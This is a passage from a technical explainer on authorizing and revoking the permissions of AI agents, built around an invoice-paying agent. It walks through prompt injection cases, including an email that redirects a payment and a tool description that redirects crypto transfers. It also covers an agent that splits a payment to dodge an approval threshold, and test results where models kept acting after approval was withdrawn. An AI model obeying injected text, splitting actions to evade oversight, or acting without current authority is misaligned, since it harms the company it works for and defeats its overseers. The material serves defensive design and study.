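An enforcement point can batch several requests in one message, but Gazitt and colleagues define them as independent of each other. Two payments in one batch could therefore both pass against the same remaining balance unless the company reserves the money separately. Usage control has the same concurrency problem. When one evaluation in a batch fails, its answer defaults to false, but when the whole batch request fails, the enforcement point receives an HTTP error and has to treat it as a refusal.

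AuthZEN's support for agents is less mature. The OpenID Foundation's *AuthZEN Working Group* page lists these extensions as drafts:

- The COAZ-MCP binding translates an MCP tool call, including its arguments, into an AuthZEN request.
- The access request profile lets an enforcement point ask for approval after certain refusals. The decision point then evaluates the request again, so the approval doesn't override the rules.
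- The obligations profile lets the decision point attach mandatory actions to its answer. An enforcement point that can't perform them can't rely on the permission.

Until the first of these is final, two products that both support AuthZEN may still describe the same tool call differently.

### One payment, from request to decision

At 10:42 the invoice agent calls `submit_payment` for draft 4471. The enforcement point, this time inside the payments server, loads the draft and sends the decision point this request:

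```json
{
  "subject": {
    "type": "user",
    "id": "dana@example.com",
    "properties": { "agent": "invoice-agent" }
  },
  "action": { "name": "submit_payment" },
  "resource": {
    "type": "payment_draft",
    "id": "4471",
    "properties": {
      "amount": 2310,
      "currency": "EUR",
      "payee": "Harlow Paper",
      "account": "HARLOW-ACCOUNT-ON-FILE"
    }
  },
  "context": {
    "time": "2026-10-06T10:42+02:00",
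    "task": "todays-invoices"
  }
}
```

The decision point checks three records that the agent can't edit. The supplier directory shows that the account belongs to Harlow Paper, an approved supplier. The ledger shows that €14,000 remains of today's €20,000 ceiling. The purchasing system shows that the company owes Harlow Paper €2,310 for delivered paper, on an invoice that falls within Dana's task.

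Let *p* be the payment, *r* the amount left today, and *o* the owner of the account. The rule permits the payment if all of these hold:

1. *p* ≤ €5,000
2. *p* ≤ *r*
3. *o* is an approved supplier
4. the company owes *o* at least *p* on an invoice within the task

Here *p* is €2,310, *r* is €14,000 and *o* is Harlow Paper, so the decision point returns true. The payments server then pays the exact version of the draft it just checked and subtracts the amount from *r*.

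### The same payment with a different account number

Suppose hidden instructions in an email lead the agent to draft the payment with a different account number. The amount, the tool and the payee's name stay the same. The new account might belong to the attacker, or to Birch Print, another approved supplier that the company owes nothing today.

| Check | Harlow's account | Attacker's account | Birch Print's account |
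|---|---|---|---|
| The agent may call `submit_payment` | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The payee's name is on the approved list | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The amount is within both limits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The account belongs to an approved supplier | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| The company owes the account's owner this amount, within Dana's task | Pass | Fail | Fail |

A check on the tool's name receives the same input in all three cases, so it must return the same result. Checking the account against the approved suppliers catches the attacker but not the misdirected payment to Birch Print. To catch that payment, the decision point needs information about what the task calls for.

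Like the authorization server, it also has to take the correct account from the supplier directory and not from the invoice.

In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated calls that used the right tool but changed the amount or the recipient. Ordinary OAuth scopes allowed all of them.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tests a middle option, in which the service checks the action and the resource together. The first token it tests is genuine, current and tied to a task, but doesn't limit the action or the resource. The second specifies both. A third version adds DPoP, and it gave the right result in all eight planned cases, including a stolen token and an action beyond its permission. But if the resource is "draft 4471", a request would still pass the check after an account number inside that draft had been changed. The researchers wrote the permissions for each task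 themselves, so the tests don't show where the right permissions would come from in practice.

### Four ways to get the rules

Yang writes general rules by hand, while Shi and colleagues have a language model write rules for each request. Sharma and colleagues' system, PAuth, has every service work out for itself which calls the request implies. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) confines each MCP server to the files, network addresses and other resources that its developer has declared.

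| System | Who or what writes the rules | Test | Attacks | Useful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrust | Its developer, by hand | 300 scenarios, then 630 more | Correct verdict in 95.0% and 96.7% | No separate measure |
| Progent | A language model, from the user's request | AgentDojo and ASB, two prompt injection benchmarks | Success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and from 70.3% to 3.9% | Roughly unchanged |
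| PAuth | A language model at each service, from the same request | 100 tasks and 634 altered calls | Stopped all 634 to ask the user | Accepted all 100 tasks |
| AgentBound | The tool's developer, with a language model's draft; the user fills in details | 14 malicious MCP servers | Stopped eight, and a ninth in part | No measure of finished tasks |

The tests differ too much to rank the systems. They do show what kind of mistake each one can catch.

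### Rules that don't depend on the task

Yang's 170 rules look for actions that are dangerous in almost any task. One example is the command `rm -rf /`, which tries to delete everything on a computer. An attacker might disguise it as `r=rm; $r -rf /`, so AgentTrust undoes nine kinds of disguise before it applies the rules. It then allows the action, allows it with a warning, blocks it or sends it to a person for review. If AgentTrust fails internally, the action also goes to review. The median delay from the check is a few milliseconds.

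The accuracy figures measure how often the verdict matched a label, so they don't separate missed attacks from needless interruptions. Yang ran the 630 scenarios on a patched version of the rules and doesn't present them as an unseen test. In the first 300 scenarios, AgentTrust usually reached the right verdict, but it assigned the right level of risk in only 73.7%.

AgentBound works at a lower level, running each MCP server in a container that blocks any access the user hasn't approved. A developer supplies a manifest listing the kinds of access the server needs, such as reading files or using the network. When the server starts, the user approves particular folders and addresses. If a weather server then tries to send data to an address the user hasn't approved, the connection fails, regardless of what the model or the server's code does.

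Bühler and colleagues generated manifests for 296 popular servers with a language model and asked the developers of 96 to review them, but most didn't reply. The reported accuracy of 80.9% corresponds to 17 of the 21 manifests on which developers gave a final answer. Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and the generated ones agreed with theirs on 96.5% of individual permissions. The generated manifests are good enough to use as first drafts, though a person should still read them.

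One of the attacks AgentBound missed closely resembles the altered Harlow payment. A server that tells the time had a tool description containing instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to another address. The transfer still went through a permitted tool to a permitted service, and only the recipient changed. AgentTrust's general rules would probably miss the Harlow payment too, because an ordinary €2,310 payment doesn't look dangerous. To catch it, a company would have to add its own rule and connect it to the supplier directory.

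Both systems are still worth having. For example, AgentBound would stop a compromised invoice reader from copying passwords off Dana's laptop, which no payment rule would do.

### Rules that come from the task

In Progent, a language model first reads the user's request and the list of tools, but no outside content. The model then writes a policy of rules on tool names and arguments. By default, Progent blocks any call the policy doesn't allow. In one example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list turns out to require reading recent messages and posting a summary on Slack, so the model proposes a wider policy.

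This creates a risk, because the model now writes rules after reading text that an attacker may control. Progent therefore has a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compare the two policies. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. If

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

then the new policy *P*′ allows nothing new, and it takes effect at once. If it allows even one new call, someone has to approve it. In tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of updates needed approval.

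To imitate a careless user, Shi and colleagues approved every policy expansion automatically in the tests that produced the table's 1.0% and 3.9%. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. The main tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Claude Sonnet 4 was less vulnerable without Progent, but adding Progent still cut the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

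*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct policies, and that malicious tool results may loosen the policy during an update. The solver addresses the second problem well, as long as the person who approves policy expansions pays attention.

It gives less protection when the first policy is too broad. Suppose the first policy allows payments to any account. The agent reads the fraudulent invoice, and the policy model adds a rule restricting payments to the account printed on it. The rule removes permissions, so it takes effect without approval. The attacker's account is now the only one the agent can pay. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within what the task requires, but the example shows why the first policy needs to name a trusted source for the account number.

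PAuth lets the services themselves check each tool call before it runs. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase bank account if the balance exceeds $1,000.

1. The user signs the text of the request, and both banks receive it.
2. Chase's own language model translates the request into a short program. Ordinary code then works out the one transfer that Chase should expect, a quarter of the balance to Citi, on condition that the balance is above $1,000.
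3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope" that records where the figure came from.
4. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 ÷ 4 = 300, and makes the transfer.

If the agent asks for $301, or names another recipient, Chase asks the user about that exact transfer. Sharma and colleagues report that PAuth "blocked" all 634 altered calls, meaning that each one triggered a question like this. A user can still approve a bad call by clicking "yes".

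PAuth is the most precise of the four, but it makes the most assumptions. The request must be unambiguous, and the user has to review it carefully. Each service needs a language model that translates the request correctly, and must report its own data truthfully. Every service can also read the request. The translation seems manageable, since four models made no errors on the AgentDojo cases, but a mistake could still allow the wrong call.

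PAuth would handle "Process today's invoices" awkwardly, because the amounts come from emails that a language model has to interpret. PAuth treats a language model's output as unpredictable, so the payments server would ask Dana about all 14 payments. Alternatively, the agent could fill in the amounts and have her confirm the full list before it starts. The account numbers could come from the supplier directory in signed envelopes. The attacker's number would then fail to match, even if the email had deceived the agent.

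### When every call is allowed but the plan is not

Suppose a supplier's invoice is for €8,000. Dana has to approve any payment above €5,000, and she is at lunch. The agent changes its plan and pays €4,000 twice. The first payment passes all four parts of the rule. The company then still owes €4,000, so the second one passes as well.

AgentTrust has seven detectors for dangerous sequences of actions, such as reading a file of secrets, encoding it and sending it to a website. They help against known attacks, but someone has to think of each sequence in advance.

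Zhu and Wang take a more general approach in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, which treats a change of plan as something that needs authorization itself. Their main example is an agent that investigates a failed software release. It may select an unreviewed version, record a review and send customer traffic to the selected version. Traffic must never reach unreviewed code. Compare two sequences:

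- Safe: select, review, route traffic
- Unsafe: select, route traffic

If a safe sequence and an unsafe one end in the same action, a checker with no memory has to treat that action the same way in both cases, so it either permits the unsafe sequence or blocks the safe one. More detailed rules about that action wouldn't help.

In Zhu and Wang's system, the user or a trusted policy service first approves a structured description of the task. It covers the permitted sequences, forbidden outcomes, available resources, outstanding duties and what counts as finished. When the agent wants to add, replace or delegate a subgoal, it has to supply evidence of the following:

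1. The proposal refers to the current version of the plan.
2. The new subgoal belongs to the same approved task, under a goal that is still active.
3. Every sequence it could lead to was already allowed.
4. None of those sequences reaches a forbidden outcome or breaks a condition that must hold throughout.
5. The subgoal uses no extra resources and drops no duty without proof that the agent has fulfilled it.
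6. Completing the subgoal really contributes to the original goal and doesn't replace it with an easier one.
7. The policy and the relevant facts are still the ones on which the evidence relies.

The third requirement is the heart of the method. Let *t* be the actions taken so far and *L* the sequences that the task permits. Write *t*⁻¹*L* for everything that may still follow *t*. If *K*ₙ contains the possible continuations of the new plan and *K*ₚ those of the goal above it, the checker requires

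*K*ₙ ⊆ *K*ₚ ∩ *t*⁻¹*L*

In the software example, suppose the only permitted order is select, review, route. Once the agent has selected a version, it may stop, review, or review and then route. The unsafe plan routes next without a review, which isn't permitted, so the checker rejects the plan before any traffic moves.

The checker ignores the agent's explanation of its plan. If it can't reach a conclusion, it blocks the change. Each action still needs its own check immediately before it takes effect. Dana's company could forbid the agent from paying more than €5,000 in total on one invoice without her approval. The checker would then refuse the plan to split the €8,000 invoice payment, before the agent paid the first half.

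Zhu and Wang exhaustively checked a small model of the system, covering 340 states and 419 transitions, and found no violation. They also wrote 48 pairs of plans, with one plan in each pair that stayed within the task and one that drifted from it. The full system completed all 48 good plans and stopped all 48 bad ones, 38 of them before any protected action. With a simple list of allowed actions instead, 33 of the 48 bad plans reached a forbidden state.

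The most informative comparison was with a checker that tracked earlier actions and examined the whole proposed continuation. It never allowed a forbidden state, but it still approved 11 bad plans: five used extra resources, five relied on outdated evidence, and one combined subgoals without the required proof. Tracking the sequence of actions therefore solves most of the problem, but not all.

The researchers also sent 258 operations, in 32 cases, through the tool-calling code of two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. Every decision matched the expected one, which shows that the system can connect to existing software. The operations were fixed in advance and no language model was involved, so the researchers still have not measured how often a real agent's plans would drift or how many sensible changes the checker would refuse.

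The number of possible sequences is also a problem. If three sub-agents each make four calls and can work in any order relative to one another, there are 12! ÷ (4! × 4! × 4!) = 34,650 possible sequences. The prototype stops at 4,096 and blocks the request. Dana's agent could avoid this by handling its invoices one at a time. Someone would also have to turn "process today's invoices" into a structured description, a step Zhu and Wang leave outside their system.

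### What these checks cannot decide

Dana's agent is allowed to read supplier records and email Harlow Paper. Suppose it emails Harlow a question about an invoice and includes a competitor's confidential prices. The call passes a permission check because the tool and the recipient are both allowed and the message is an ordinary text argument. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* identifies this as a limit of permissions for single calls, which can't inspect sensitive content sent to an authorized destination. A filter might recognize a copied price list, but it could easily miss a paraphrase.

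A better check has to record where information came from and where it may go. Surapani and colleagues would keep this record separate from the record of delegated authority. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests that once an agent has handled sensitive data, it should be barred from outside services until someone clears it. That would be too restrictive for an invoice agent, which reads confidential records and writes to suppliers all morning. Systems such as CaMeL and FIDES track information more precisely, but Shi and colleagues note that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design and reduces useful work, while FIDES needs someone to label the data sources first.

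Stricter rules don't necessarily solve the problem, and they can block legitimate calls. In the tests for *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, strict permissions based on one reference solution could reject legitimate calls whose arguments differed from that solution's.

Checks on tool calls also can't show whether the agent has chosen well among permitted options. If Dana asks it to find a cheap printer and a seller's web page leads it to choose a poor one, the purchase may satisfy every rule. The checks don't cover the agent's reply to Dana either, because the reply isn't a tool call. The agent might tell her that it has verified Harlow's new bank details when it has only read them in an email. An approval screen should therefore show the account number from the payments server beside the one in the supplier directory, without relying on the agent's summary.

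## Withdrawing access while the agent is still working

A check before each call is reliable only if it uses current information. Suppose Dana's employer suspends her while her agent is paying invoices through an outside payments company. The agent's token is still valid, so the company has no reason to refuse the payments. Someone must tell the company about the suspension, and the company must act on it before the next payment goes out.

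### How one company tells another

The Shared Signals Framework is a standard way for organisations to send each other security news about accounts they have in common. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines a set of messages for it. The OpenID Foundation made both final in 2025. Dana's suspension would travel like this:

1. Well before any trouble, the payments company sets up an event stream with the employer's identity provider. They agree which events the stream carries and whether the identity provider pushes them or the payments company collects them.
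2. At 9:30 an administrator disables Dana's account, and the identity provider ends her sessions.
3. The identity provider writes a security event token. Despite the name, this gives no access to anything. It is a short signed message that identifies Dana's session, the type of event ("session revoked") and the time.
4. The identity provider sends the message to the payments company.
5. The payments company verifies the signature, confirms that the message is meant for it and acknowledges receipt.
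6. It looks up Dana's session, closes it and invalidates the tokens that depend on it. The agent's next call fails with a 401 error.

The standards leave step 6 to the payments company, since CAEP reports that something has happened and the receiver decides how to respond. The acknowledgement in step 5 shows only that the message arrived. Step 6 also fails if the agent has its own account and the payments company never recorded that the agent acts for Dana.

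CAEP's event types mostly come from a world of employees and laptops.

| Event | What it reports | Use for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Session revoked | A session has ended | Works if the service can link the agent's tokens to that session |
| Token claims change | A fact stated in a token, such as a role, has changed | Could report a lower payment limit, if the token states the limit |
| Credential change | Someone has added, changed or revoked a password, passkey or certificate | Fits an agent that signs in with a certificate |
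| Assurance level change | The strength of a login has changed | Describes how a person signed in |
| Device compliance change | A device has stopped meeting company rules, or meets them again | Describes the machine the agent runs on |
| Session established, session presented | A session has begun or is in use | Could reveal one session in two places |
| Risk level change | The sender's estimate of risk has changed | Can cover an agent, if both sides agree how to identify it |

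There is no standard event for a provider switching the agent to another model, a tool gaining new capabilities or a task ending. A company can define its own event types in the same message format, but they have no effect until the receiver's software is programmed to handle them. For now, CAEP works well for reporting that Dana has lost her access, but not for reporting that her agent has changed.

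### Microsoft's continuous access evaluation

Microsoft has run such a system in its own cloud for several years. Exchange Online, SharePoint Online and Teams subscribe to events from Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. The events cover a deleted or disabled account, a changed password, newly enabled multi-factor authentication, refresh tokens revoked by an administrator, and a high risk rating for the user. After such an event, the service rejects the user's token and sends the client back to Entra ID for a new one. Entra ID does not issue one if the account is disabled.

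Because services no longer depend on expiry to catch these events, Microsoft lets the tokens last longer, up to 28 hours for clients that support the system, according to its documentation, compared with 60 to 90 minutes for ordinary access tokens. Microsoft aims for a near-real-time response but warns that an event can take up to 15 minutes to arrive. It enforces rules about network location immediately. Changes to group membership and access policies can take up to a day to apply, although Microsoft has cut the delay for some policy changes to two hours.

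How quickly an administrator can stop an agent therefore depends on how they withdraw its access. At 400 calls an hour, the agent could make 100 more calls after the administrator disables Dana's account, or 9,600 more after the administrator removes her from the group that may make payments.

Microsoft also has a version for workload identities, which are programs that sign in as themselves. It responds when an administrator disables or deletes the program's account, or when Microsoft rates it as high risk. This is closer to what an agent needs, but it still responds to the state of the account and not to what the agent has read.

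### Where the delay comes from

The time between a failure and the last call it allows has three parts. Detection, *D*, lasts until some system records that something is wrong. Delivery, *L*, lasts until the news reaches the service. Then the service may keep using a stored decision for a further time, *C*. In the exposure formula from earlier, these add up to the time for which access continues:

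*N* = *r* × (*D* + *L* + *C*)

Suppose the personnel department takes 10 minutes to have Dana's account disabled, the event takes 15 minutes to arrive, and the payments company caches its decisions for 5 minutes.

| Part of the delay | Minutes | Calls at 400 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 10 | 67 |
| Delivery | 15 | 100 |
| Cached decisions | 5 | 33 |
| Total | 30 | 200 |

Faster delivery would help most here. With the fraudulent Harlow email, most of the delay would come from detection. If nobody noticed the redirected payments for three hours, the agent would make 1,200 calls before there was any event to send, and instant delivery would prevent only 100 of the calls that followed.

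The cached part is the easiest to control. Shajari suggests that an enforcement point relying on a local copy of the agent's authority should set a maximum age for that copy. If it can't confirm the current state within that time, it should block serious actions or ask for a new decision. This reduces the gap but doesn't close it, because even a fresh copy can be out of date by the time the action takes effect.

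A company can also limit how many calls an agent makes between checks, instead of how much time passes. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) compares the two. With a time limit, a faster agent can do more damage before its next check. With a budget of *n* calls per check, an agent that has already made *k* calls can make at most *n* − *k* more after its access is revoked, however fast it works. If an agent speeds up from 400 calls an hour to 4,000, a five-minute time limit allows up to 333 calls after revocation, while a budget of 20 still allows at most 20. However, the budget applies to each permission separately, so several sub-agents with their own budgets can exceed it together. For payments, the budget should probably be one call per check.

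Attackers can also exploit fast withdrawal. Shajari describes an "authority-denial" attack, in which someone fakes signs of trouble so that the system keeps cutting the agent's access and cancelling its pending work. A receiver that closes every session after any warning would make this attack easy.

### Permissions that end when a step ends

All of these signals come from outside the task. Access can also become unnecessary when the agent finishes the step that required it, which no identity provider would detect. PORTICO, the monitor for coding agents that Santos-Grueiro published in June 2026, handles this case. In the example introduced earlier, the agent adds a timeout setting to `src/api.py` and carries it into `src/serialization.py`.

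1. **Request.** The agent can use the first file, its test and the test command. A contract written before the task allows it to ask for the second file. It first tries to read some packaging notes, which the monitor refuses because no rule mentions them. Then it asks for the second file.
2. **Grant.** The monitor finds a matching rule and creates handles for reading and writing that file. A handle is a reference that works only for one task, grant, resource and kind of action. Creating it doesn't open the file.
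3. **Use.** The agent reads and edits the file through the handles.
4. **Closure.** The monitor itself launched the tests, and they pass. It cancels the grant and removes the handles from the options that it shows the model.
5. **Refused reuse.** The agent tries an old handle. The monitor recognizes that the grant has closed and refuses before anything touches the file.

The agent can't reopen the grant by explaining why it needs the file again. Reopening it requires a new event from a trusted source, such as a person's approval or the surrounding software starting a new phase. PORTICO removes the agent's ability to act on the file but doesn't clear the model's context, which may still contain the file's name and contents.

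In the matched comparison described earlier, PORTICO refused all ten late reads and all six late writes, and the version without closure allowed them all. Santos-Grueiro repeated the write test with a live model, covering writing files, changing the version-control system and sending data over the network. PORTICO again allowed none of the six forbidden actions, and the other version allowed all six. Both allowed all six legitimate uses. A separate answer file, which the monitor never read, determined whether each late action was forbidden.

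These tests are small, and repeated runs of the same task aren't independent samples. The researcher also supplied the late instruction to reuse the handle, so the counts don't show how often a working agent would try to do so.

The effect of closing permissions on task completion is less predictable. PORTICO and a version that never withdrew access both completed all fourteen tasks in real Python projects. In a harder follow-up with several models, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 runs, while the version without closure completed all 42. Some contracts closed a permission too early or gave the agent no trusted way to regain it, and some models didn't request it back. Builders who copy this design need to take as much care over restoring permissions as over closing them.

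PORTICO's tests also handled one request at a time. If the monitor has already permitted a write when the closure arrives, removing the handle from the agent's options is too late to stop it. The system has to check the handle again just before the write.

### The order that waited in a queue

The queued trading order described earlier is an example of this gap. In Shajari's November 2026 paper on Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization (ACCA), the system approves the order under version 41 of the agent's authority (the paper calls each version an epoch). While the order waits, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit, and the version becomes 42. A worker program that treats the order as already approved would trade under a limit that no longer exists. An enforcement point that checks the version before executing the order would refuse it, and the order would then need a full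 decision under the new limit.

The version number changes only when the agent's authority changes. In one of Shajari's tests, a new colour theme on a dashboard did not change it. In another, an unfamiliar market reduced the largest permitted order from $10,000 to $1,000 and raised the version from 1 to 2. When the market returned to normal, the limit went back to $10,000 under version 3. An order approved under version 1 therefore stays invalid, even though the limits are the same as when the system approved it.

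An agent can lose one approval while its general authority stays the same. Shajari's example is an $8,000 order that needs clearance from a compliance team. If the team withdraws its clearance, the agent's $10,000 limit doesn't change, so neither does the authority version. ACCA proposes another version number for such supporting facts, but the prototype doesn't include it.

In Shajari's test, the system approved an order under version 1 and moved to version 2. The old approval then went directly to a gateway on the same machine. The gateway refused it, and a simulated broker received no call. The test didn't include the queue, a real broker, delayed confirmations, retries or a change that arrives after the gateway's last check. Shajari designed the system, wrote the program and chose the scenarios, all within one trading application. Shajari has also applied for patents on parts of the approach.

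Two weaknesses would remain in a larger test. A version number can't reflect a change that nobody has noticed, so detection time matters here too. The prototype also keeps only one version number for all of an agent's authority. If Dana's employer used the prototype to lower her agent's payment limit, the agent's pending address correction would become invalid as well.

How much a version check achieves depends on where it happens. Shajari distinguishes several arrangements, including these:

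| Last check of the version | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| When the request arrives | The authority changes while the action waits |
| Just before the call to an outside provider | The authority changes before the provider accepts the call |
| Inside the provider, as it accepts the call | Depends on how well the provider keeps its copy of the version current |
| In the same database transaction as the change itself | An outdated change can't be saved, provided the transaction also covers the version |

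A payment passes through several such points. The company creates an internal instruction, releases it to the program that connects to the bank, waits for the bank to accept it, and records it in the ledger. A supplier who promises that "revoked payments can't go through" should say which of these points the promise covers.

### Checking approval at the moment of the effect

The check in the last row of the table is the strongest. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a check of this kind, called commit-time authorization, and sets out what it must contain. In the same indivisible step that makes a change permanent, the service confirms that the agent's approval is still in force, that the facts behind it are still true, that any required earlier steps are complete, that the request matches the approved action exactly, and that nobody has cancelled this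 route to the action.

A single approval must meet all of these conditions. Suppose Dana approves version 7 of an €8,000 draft, and a colleague then edits it to create version 8. Dana's manager approves version 8 but later withdraws that approval. A server that checks each condition separately would find Dana's live approval of the draft and the manager's approval of the current version. It would then make the payment, even though nobody currently approves version 8.

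If *J* stands for an approval with its supporting evidence and *s* for a required condition, the careless server tests

∀*s* ∃*J*: *J* satisfies *s*

while commit-time authorization requires

∃*J* ∀*s*: *J* satisfies *s*

Santos-Grueiro found this particular mix-up only in constructed cases, but simpler mismatches occur in real products. The paper collects 17 security advisories for the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code and the agent OpenClaw, and all the flaws have since been fixed. In five, the product still accepted an approval after a relevant change, such as someone rewriting a script after the user had approved a command that ran it. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval didn't cover. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection is weak evidence of how common such faults are in other products.

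A service that holds both the approval and the payment can easily handle them in a single transaction. If they belong to different services, the approval service can issue a reservation that works once, for one exact action, and soon expires. The payments server uses up the reservation in the same transaction as the payment. Revoking the original approval doesn't cancel a reservation already issued, so the reservation can still be used for up to *τ* + 2*ε* after the revocation, where *τ* is its lifetime. The 2*ε* allows for disagreement between clocks that are each within *ε* of the true time.

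That lifetime can be very short. With sixteen workers changing different records, about 96% of requests finished within a limit of 100 milliseconds, and practically all finished within a limit of 300 milliseconds.

### What agents do when approval disappears

A simpler plan would be to tell the agent about the withdrawal and rely on it to stop. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models and eighteen office-style tasks. The instructions allowed the agent to make each change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. Depending on the test, the agent either received no signal, received a factual notice, or had a tool for checking the status. The table shows how often it finished the task without authority.

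| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

The totals for Fable 5 are lower because Anthropic's filters refused the other runs as possible cybersecurity work.

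A notice is worth sending because it works very well with the stronger models. A status tool works only if the agent uses it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet 5.5 in 12. The first column makes the agents look worse than they were, because in many of those runs they had no way to discover the change. But even when their ordinary reading tools could have revealed it, GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead in 8 of 14 cases and Sonnet 5.5 in 9.

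Some failures can't be prevented by the model because they happen between its turns. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, can pause a call until a person approves it. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, the owner changed the underlying record during the pause, and LangChain then ran the approved call without checking again. The model had no turn in between, so a better model wouldn't have changed the result in either set of runs. Without a commit-time check, all 28 writes went through without valid authority. With the check added, the system refused all 28 in the matching runs.

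Success scores can hide actions taken without permission. On three customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, four of the five models made every change after the customer's approval was no longer in effect, and the official scorer gave them full marks. The scorer compares the final database with the expected one and doesn't check whether the agent still had permission.

An agent can sometimes continue the job after a refusal. In another test, agents fixed a bug and then lost permission to publish the fix to the live system. Their instructions had named a separately approved test system as an alternative, and GPT-5.6 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5 published there after the refusal in 11 of 12 runs. In the remaining run, the agent stopped. Dana's agent could also have an alternative, such as leaving the draft for another employee to approve.

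### Whether a model can keep track of withdrawn permission

Even if the agent received every notice, it would still have to work out what each one meant for its own access. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is difficult. Suppose a company gives Agent 1 permission to export some data, and Agent 1 passes that permission to Agent 2. If the company then revokes Agent 1's permission, Agent 2 has to stop, unless the company had also given it permission directly. The two cases look the same before the revocation, because both agents may export the data in each.

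A list of current permissions is therefore not enough. Suppose the company authorizes agent 1, agent 1 authorizes agent 2, and so on to agent *N*. Anyone earlier in the chain may also have directly authorized someone further down. There are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 such possible shortcuts. None of them changes who has access today, but each could determine who keeps it after a future revocation. To always identify who keeps access, a system must distinguish at least 2^(*N*(*N*−1)/2) situations. For five agents, that means 10 shortcuts and 1,024 situations. A database can easily store the 10 bits that record which shortcuts exist, but a summary written for another purpose may leave them out.

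Choi and colleagues built pairs of cases that differ only in this way and counted a pair as correct when a model answered both halves correctly. Four open-weight models that received a short extract of past events got between 0 and 2 of 16 pairs right. When a trusted service also supplied the current decision, they got 15 or 16. GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 pairs right from the full history and none from the extract. The extracts for the two halves of each pair were identical in that test, so the model could not have told them apart by reasoning.

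In a more realistic test, two models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, kept their own notes as permissions changed. The notes had room for a complete record.

| What the model had when it answered | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| An exact record from a trusted ledger | 94 of 96 pairs | 88 of 96 pairs |
| The full history | 90 of 96 | 86 of 96 |
| Its own notes | 57 of 96 | 61 of 96 |

Some notes were wrong, and the model sometimes answered incorrectly even when its notes contained enough information. When permissions had expired, 30 of Gemma's 32 pairs of notes passed the researchers' checks, but it answered only 15 of those 30 correctly. The study tested only a few models on artificial cases, and a stronger model might keep better notes. But a ledger outside the model can hold the exact answer, so there is little reason to depend on better notes.

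Choi and colleagues also compared a system that carried out whatever the model proposed with one that checked the ledger before acting. The model made eight unauthorized attempts in each system. The first carried out all eight, and the second carried out none.

Withdrawn information can also come back through shared memory. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), three agents share one store. One carries out a task, another independently reviews what the rules require, and the third plans the next request. The reviewer should catch a mistake based on a revoked rule, but it may retrieve the same rule from the store. Agreement rose from 81.7% to 96.3% when the store included the first agent's record of its decision. Filtering revoked entries out of the store reduced the spread to 0 of 810. If Dana's company withdraws a payment rule, it should therefore remove the rule from what agents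 can retrieve, as well as from the policy.

### Effects that have already happened

Stopping new calls doesn't deal with work already under way. Shajari points to *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026), which sets a demanding standard for when a withdrawal is complete. The company must end the authority at its source, block its use at every service that could act on it, and then account for each queue, worker and channel that might still carry it. Only after all these steps, and not just after revoking a token, can the company conclude that the old permission will have no new effects.

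When the news of Dana's suspension arrives, her agent's work may be in several states, and each needs a different response.

| State of the work | Response |
|---|---|
| Payment drafted but not submitted | Keep the draft and block its submission |
| Payment waiting in a queue | Refuse it at the final check |
| Payment sent to the bank, with no reply yet | Ask the bank what happened before anyone tries again |
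| Payment accepted by the bank | Request a cancellation or recall, if the bank offers one |
| Confidential prices emailed to a supplier | Limit the damage and tell those affected, because nobody can withdraw the information |

The unanswered payment is the easiest case to get wrong. If another agent takes over and retries, the supplier may be paid twice. Giving every attempt at the same payment the same reference number lets the bank recognize a repeat, but it doesn't cancel the original payment. Shajari argues more generally that cancellation and compensation are useful but don't replace prevention, since a provider that has irrevocably accepted an action won't undo it just because a version number changed.

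The company also has to decide how far back to review the agent's actions. Payments the agent made before Dana's suspension at 9:30 had valid authority and can normally stand. For an injected email, the review should start from when the agent read it. If the agent read it at 11:00 and someone noticed at 11:40, the company needs to review every action in those 40 minutes, about 267 calls at the faster rate. To find them, it needs a log that records each call and what the agent had read before making it.

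## Using behaviour to adjust access, and deciding when to ask a person

When a forged email redirects an agent's payments, the identity provider has no event to send, so hours may pass before anyone notices. The agent's behaviour might give an earlier sign. If the agent starts editing records it has never touched, or the gateway begins refusing its calls, a monitor could reduce its access before anyone works out what went wrong. Such monitors usually combine these signs into a trust score, which rises when the agent behaves as expected and falls when it doesn't.

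### How a trust score becomes a permission

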